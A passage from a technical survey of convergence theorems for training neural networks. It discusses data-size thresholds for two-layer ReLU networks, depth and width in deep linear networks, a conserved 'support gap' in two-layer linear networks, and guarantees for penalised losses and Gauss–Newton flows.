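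These failures do not show that small networks need d to be as large as Cn². Dana and colleagues measured where training starts to fail by training 500 two-layer ReLU networks on random inputs with d = 100 and between 2,500 and 3,500 examples. The networks had 38 or 39 neurons, a width of order log n, as in their proof. Almost all runs succeeded up to about n = 2,900, and almost none did above 3,100. The failed runs ended with a loss of at most about 0.6% of its starting value.

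For d = 100, their theorem covers about five random examples, far fewer than training handles in practice. With 30 neurons and d between 10 and 100, the threshold grew in proportion to d. With d = 30 and between 50 and 400 neurons, the threshold grew more slowly than the width.

The threshold in the first experiment is close to the limit given by counting parameters. A network with 39 neurons and 100 inputs has 3,939 parameters, so training succeeded with about three quarters as many examples as parameters. Dana and colleagues note that interpolating networks exist past the threshold, but gradient descent fails to find them.

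The criterion for success can misclassify runs in either direction. Dana and colleagues stopped a run and counted it as a success once the sum of its squared errors fell below about 1, the smallest squared label. At that point every example must have an active neuron, from which they conclude that the loss will go to zero. That conclusion requires inputs that are linearly independent or close to it, and 2,500 inputs in 100 dimensions cannot be. They counted a run as a failure if it did not reach the threshold within about 1,500 steps, so some of the failures may have succeeded with more steps. The sharp change near n = 3,000 is probably real, but its exact position depends on these choices.

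Common data sets have far more examples than input coordinates. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, so at most 784 of them can be linearly independent. For random inputs of dimension d = 784, the theorem for nearly orthogonal data covers about 14 examples, while the failure theorem applies only with on the order of d³ log d examples, or about 3 billion. A data set of MNIST's size lies between these limits, so neither theorem applies.

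### Depth as a separate obstacle

Depth can slow training even when the data are trivial. *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Shamir, 2018) studies networks with identity activations and one neuron per layer, so the output is the input times the product of L weights. With the usual random initialization, gradient descent needs a number of steps exponential in L.

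The reason is that the starting weights are standard normal, and the product of many such numbers is usually tiny. The logarithm of the absolute value of a standard normal number averages about −0.64, so the product of 50 of them typically has a size of about e^(−32), or 10⁻¹⁴. The derivative with respect to any one weight contains the product of all the others, so the gradient is about equally small and the first steps change almost nothing. The square of the product averages 1 only because rare starts have enormous products. Shamir's experiments suggest that some networks with more than one neuron per layer have the same problem.

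Du and Hu (2019), in *Width Provably Matters in Optimization for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, proved that width removes this obstacle. In a layer with m neurons, the length of the signal changes by an average over m random terms, so the fluctuations are much smaller. With 50 layers of 500 neurons, the length typically changes by about a quarter in total instead of by a factor of 10¹⁴. They show that gradient descent from a Gaussian start converges at a linear rate, with high probability, if the width is at least of order

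L r κ³ × (the number of outputs),

up to logarithms and a factor for the size of the best linear map. Here r is the rank of the input matrix and κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of XᵀX. The number of steps is of order κ log(1/ε) for an accuracy ε, the same as for linear regression.

The theorem makes no assumption about the data. Since r is at most d, the required width stops growing with n once n exceeds d, if κ stays bounded. But a linear network can do no better than the best linear fit, whose loss is usually above zero when n > d. When the inputs are linearly independent, the loss goes to zero, but then r = n and the required width grows with n.

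Gradient descent on narrow deep networks can also avoid exponential time. The lower bound applies to random initialisation, whereas Chatterjee's positive initialisation starts with the product of the later weights far from zero.

### The balance between two linear layers

For two-layer linear networks, Zhang and Peyré (2026), in *Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training*, identified a number that determines a guaranteed speed. With one output, their network is

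f(x) = (1/m) Σ_r a_r (u_r · x),

and both the a_r and the u_r train. Gradient flow conserves several quantities that compare the two layers. They generalise a² − u² in the one-neuron network. From these, Zhang and Peyré compute a "support gap" g ≥ 0, which stays constant during training. If g is positive, the loss converges to that of the best linear fit, and the excess decays at least as fast as e^(−2κgt). For the squared loss, κ now stands for the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of XᵀX/n, which is λ_X when the inputs are linearly independent. The time t refers to gradient flow on S/2, sped up by a factor of m.

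In the one-neuron network with a single input coordinate, g = |a² − u²|. The start (1, 0) has g = 1, which gives the rate e^(−4t) on the clock of S, as before. The failing start (1, −1) has g = 0. Adding a second neuron that starts at (1, 1) raises g to 2, because the two neurons do not lie on the same line through the origin, and training then succeeds.

Suppose the network has one output and its initial weights are all drawn from Gaussians with the same variance. If the width m is at most d/16, the gap g is zero with a probability that approaches one exponentially fast in d. For d = 1,000, this covers every width up to 62. The theorem gives no guarantee when g = 0, and Zhang and Peyré leave open whether these runs converge.

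For a single neuron with two or more input coordinates, the gap is a² − |u|² if this is positive and zero otherwise. A positive gap requires the output weight a to be larger in magnitude than the weight vector u, the same kind of imbalance that Dana and colleagues need for ReLU neurons. In high dimension a random weight vector is long, so initializing all weights with equal variance produces the opposite imbalance, and the gap is zero.

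Changing the initialisation solves the problem. If all the u_r start at zero and at least one a_r starts nonzero, g is the average of the a_r², which is positive at every width, including m = 1. Chatterjee's positive initialisation has the same form, but for two-layer linear networks with one output, convergence is guaranteed without large output weights.

The guarantee still holds for gradient descent with small enough steps. Zhang and Peyré extend it to deep linear networks with residual connections, but only by also assuming that the layers' weights stay bounded throughout training.

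### Guarantees for a different objective

Some theorems hold for any width and any data because they change the loss that training minimises. Gopalani and Mukherjee (2022), in *Global Convergence of SGD On Two Layer Neural Nets*, add a penalty on the squared weights to the squared loss. For smooth bounded activations such as tanh and the sigmoid, they prove that stochastic gradient descent converges to the global minima of the penalised loss if the starting weights come from a suitable distribution. Gopalani, Jha and Mukherjee (2023), in *Global Convergence of SGD For Logistic Loss on Two Layer Neural Nets*, prove the same for the logistic loss used in classification. In both papers, the penalty's strength does not need to grow with the width.

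The penalty makes the loss a Villani function. Roughly, such a function rises towards infinity steeply enough, compared with its curvature, that noisy gradient descent eventually explores the whole weight space instead of drifting away. This rules out what happened with the single sigmoid neuron, whose weights grew without bound while its loss stayed above ½. The noise is needed because the penalised loss can still have bad local minima, which gradient descent cannot escape without it.

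S is generally not zero at the global minimum of the penalised loss. For the one-neuron network, adding c(a² + u²) with c between 0 and 1 moves the minimum to au = 1 − c, where S = c². With c = 0.1, S is 0.01 at the minimum, and with c ≥ 1 the best weights are zero. The theorem applies to networks that are too small to fit the data, so it cannot imply interpolation.

Both papers also prove that a continuous-time version of stochastic gradient descent converges exponentially fast, including for the softplus activation. However, the constant in the exponent can be tiny when the noise has to carry the weights over a high barrier. In the PL-based theorems, by contrast, the loss falls at every step and the rate follows from an explicit lower bound.

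### Guarantees for a different algorithm

Another approach keeps the network at a fixed finite width and replaces plain gradient descent. Zheng, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Global Convergence and Error Propagation in Neural Gradient Flows*, treat the network as a function on a continuous domain. They minimise a quantity that is strongly convex in that function but not in the weights. Each outer step of training minimises this quantity plus a penalty on the distance from the current function.

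Within an outer step, Zheng and colleagues use a Gauss–Newton-type flow, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of a matrix built from the network's derivatives. This moves the function itself along the steepest descent direction that the network can follow. The functions reachable by small weight changes form a smooth curved surface, and they analyse the flow on it using Riemannian geometry, the geometry of such surfaces. If the penalty is strong enough, the problem is convex in this geometry on the part of the surface that the flow visits. The flow then converges to the unique minimum of that outer step at a linear rate.

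The assumptions replace width, and they are strong:

- The best next function must be reachable by a small change of the weights. Zheng and colleagues derive this from a small enough outer step and the requirement that distant weights do not produce nearly the same function.
- The derivatives of the network with respect to its p weights must be linearly independent as functions near the current weights. Two identical neurons violate this, because raising a weight in one and lowering it in the other has no first-order effect. The symmetric start in Chatterjee's experiments is therefore excluded.
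- The network must be able to approximate the exact next function in every outer step, up to an error ε.

Requiring linearly independent derivatives is almost the reverse of the condition in the kernel proofs. Those proofs need the n output gradients to be linearly independent, which requires p ≥ n. With a finite set of n examples, the p derivatives can be linearly independent only if p ≤ n. Both conditions can hold only when p = n, so the theorem is not suited to overparameterised networks on a finite training set.

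The conclusion is also weaker than interpolation. The iterates come within a distance proportional to δ of the best possible function, where δ combines the approximation error ε with the error from stopping each inner flow early. Zheng and colleagues analyse the stopping error in detail but do not work out how ε depends on the network's size. A network too small to approximate the target still satisfies the theorem, but with a large ε, so the guarantee barely limits its loss.
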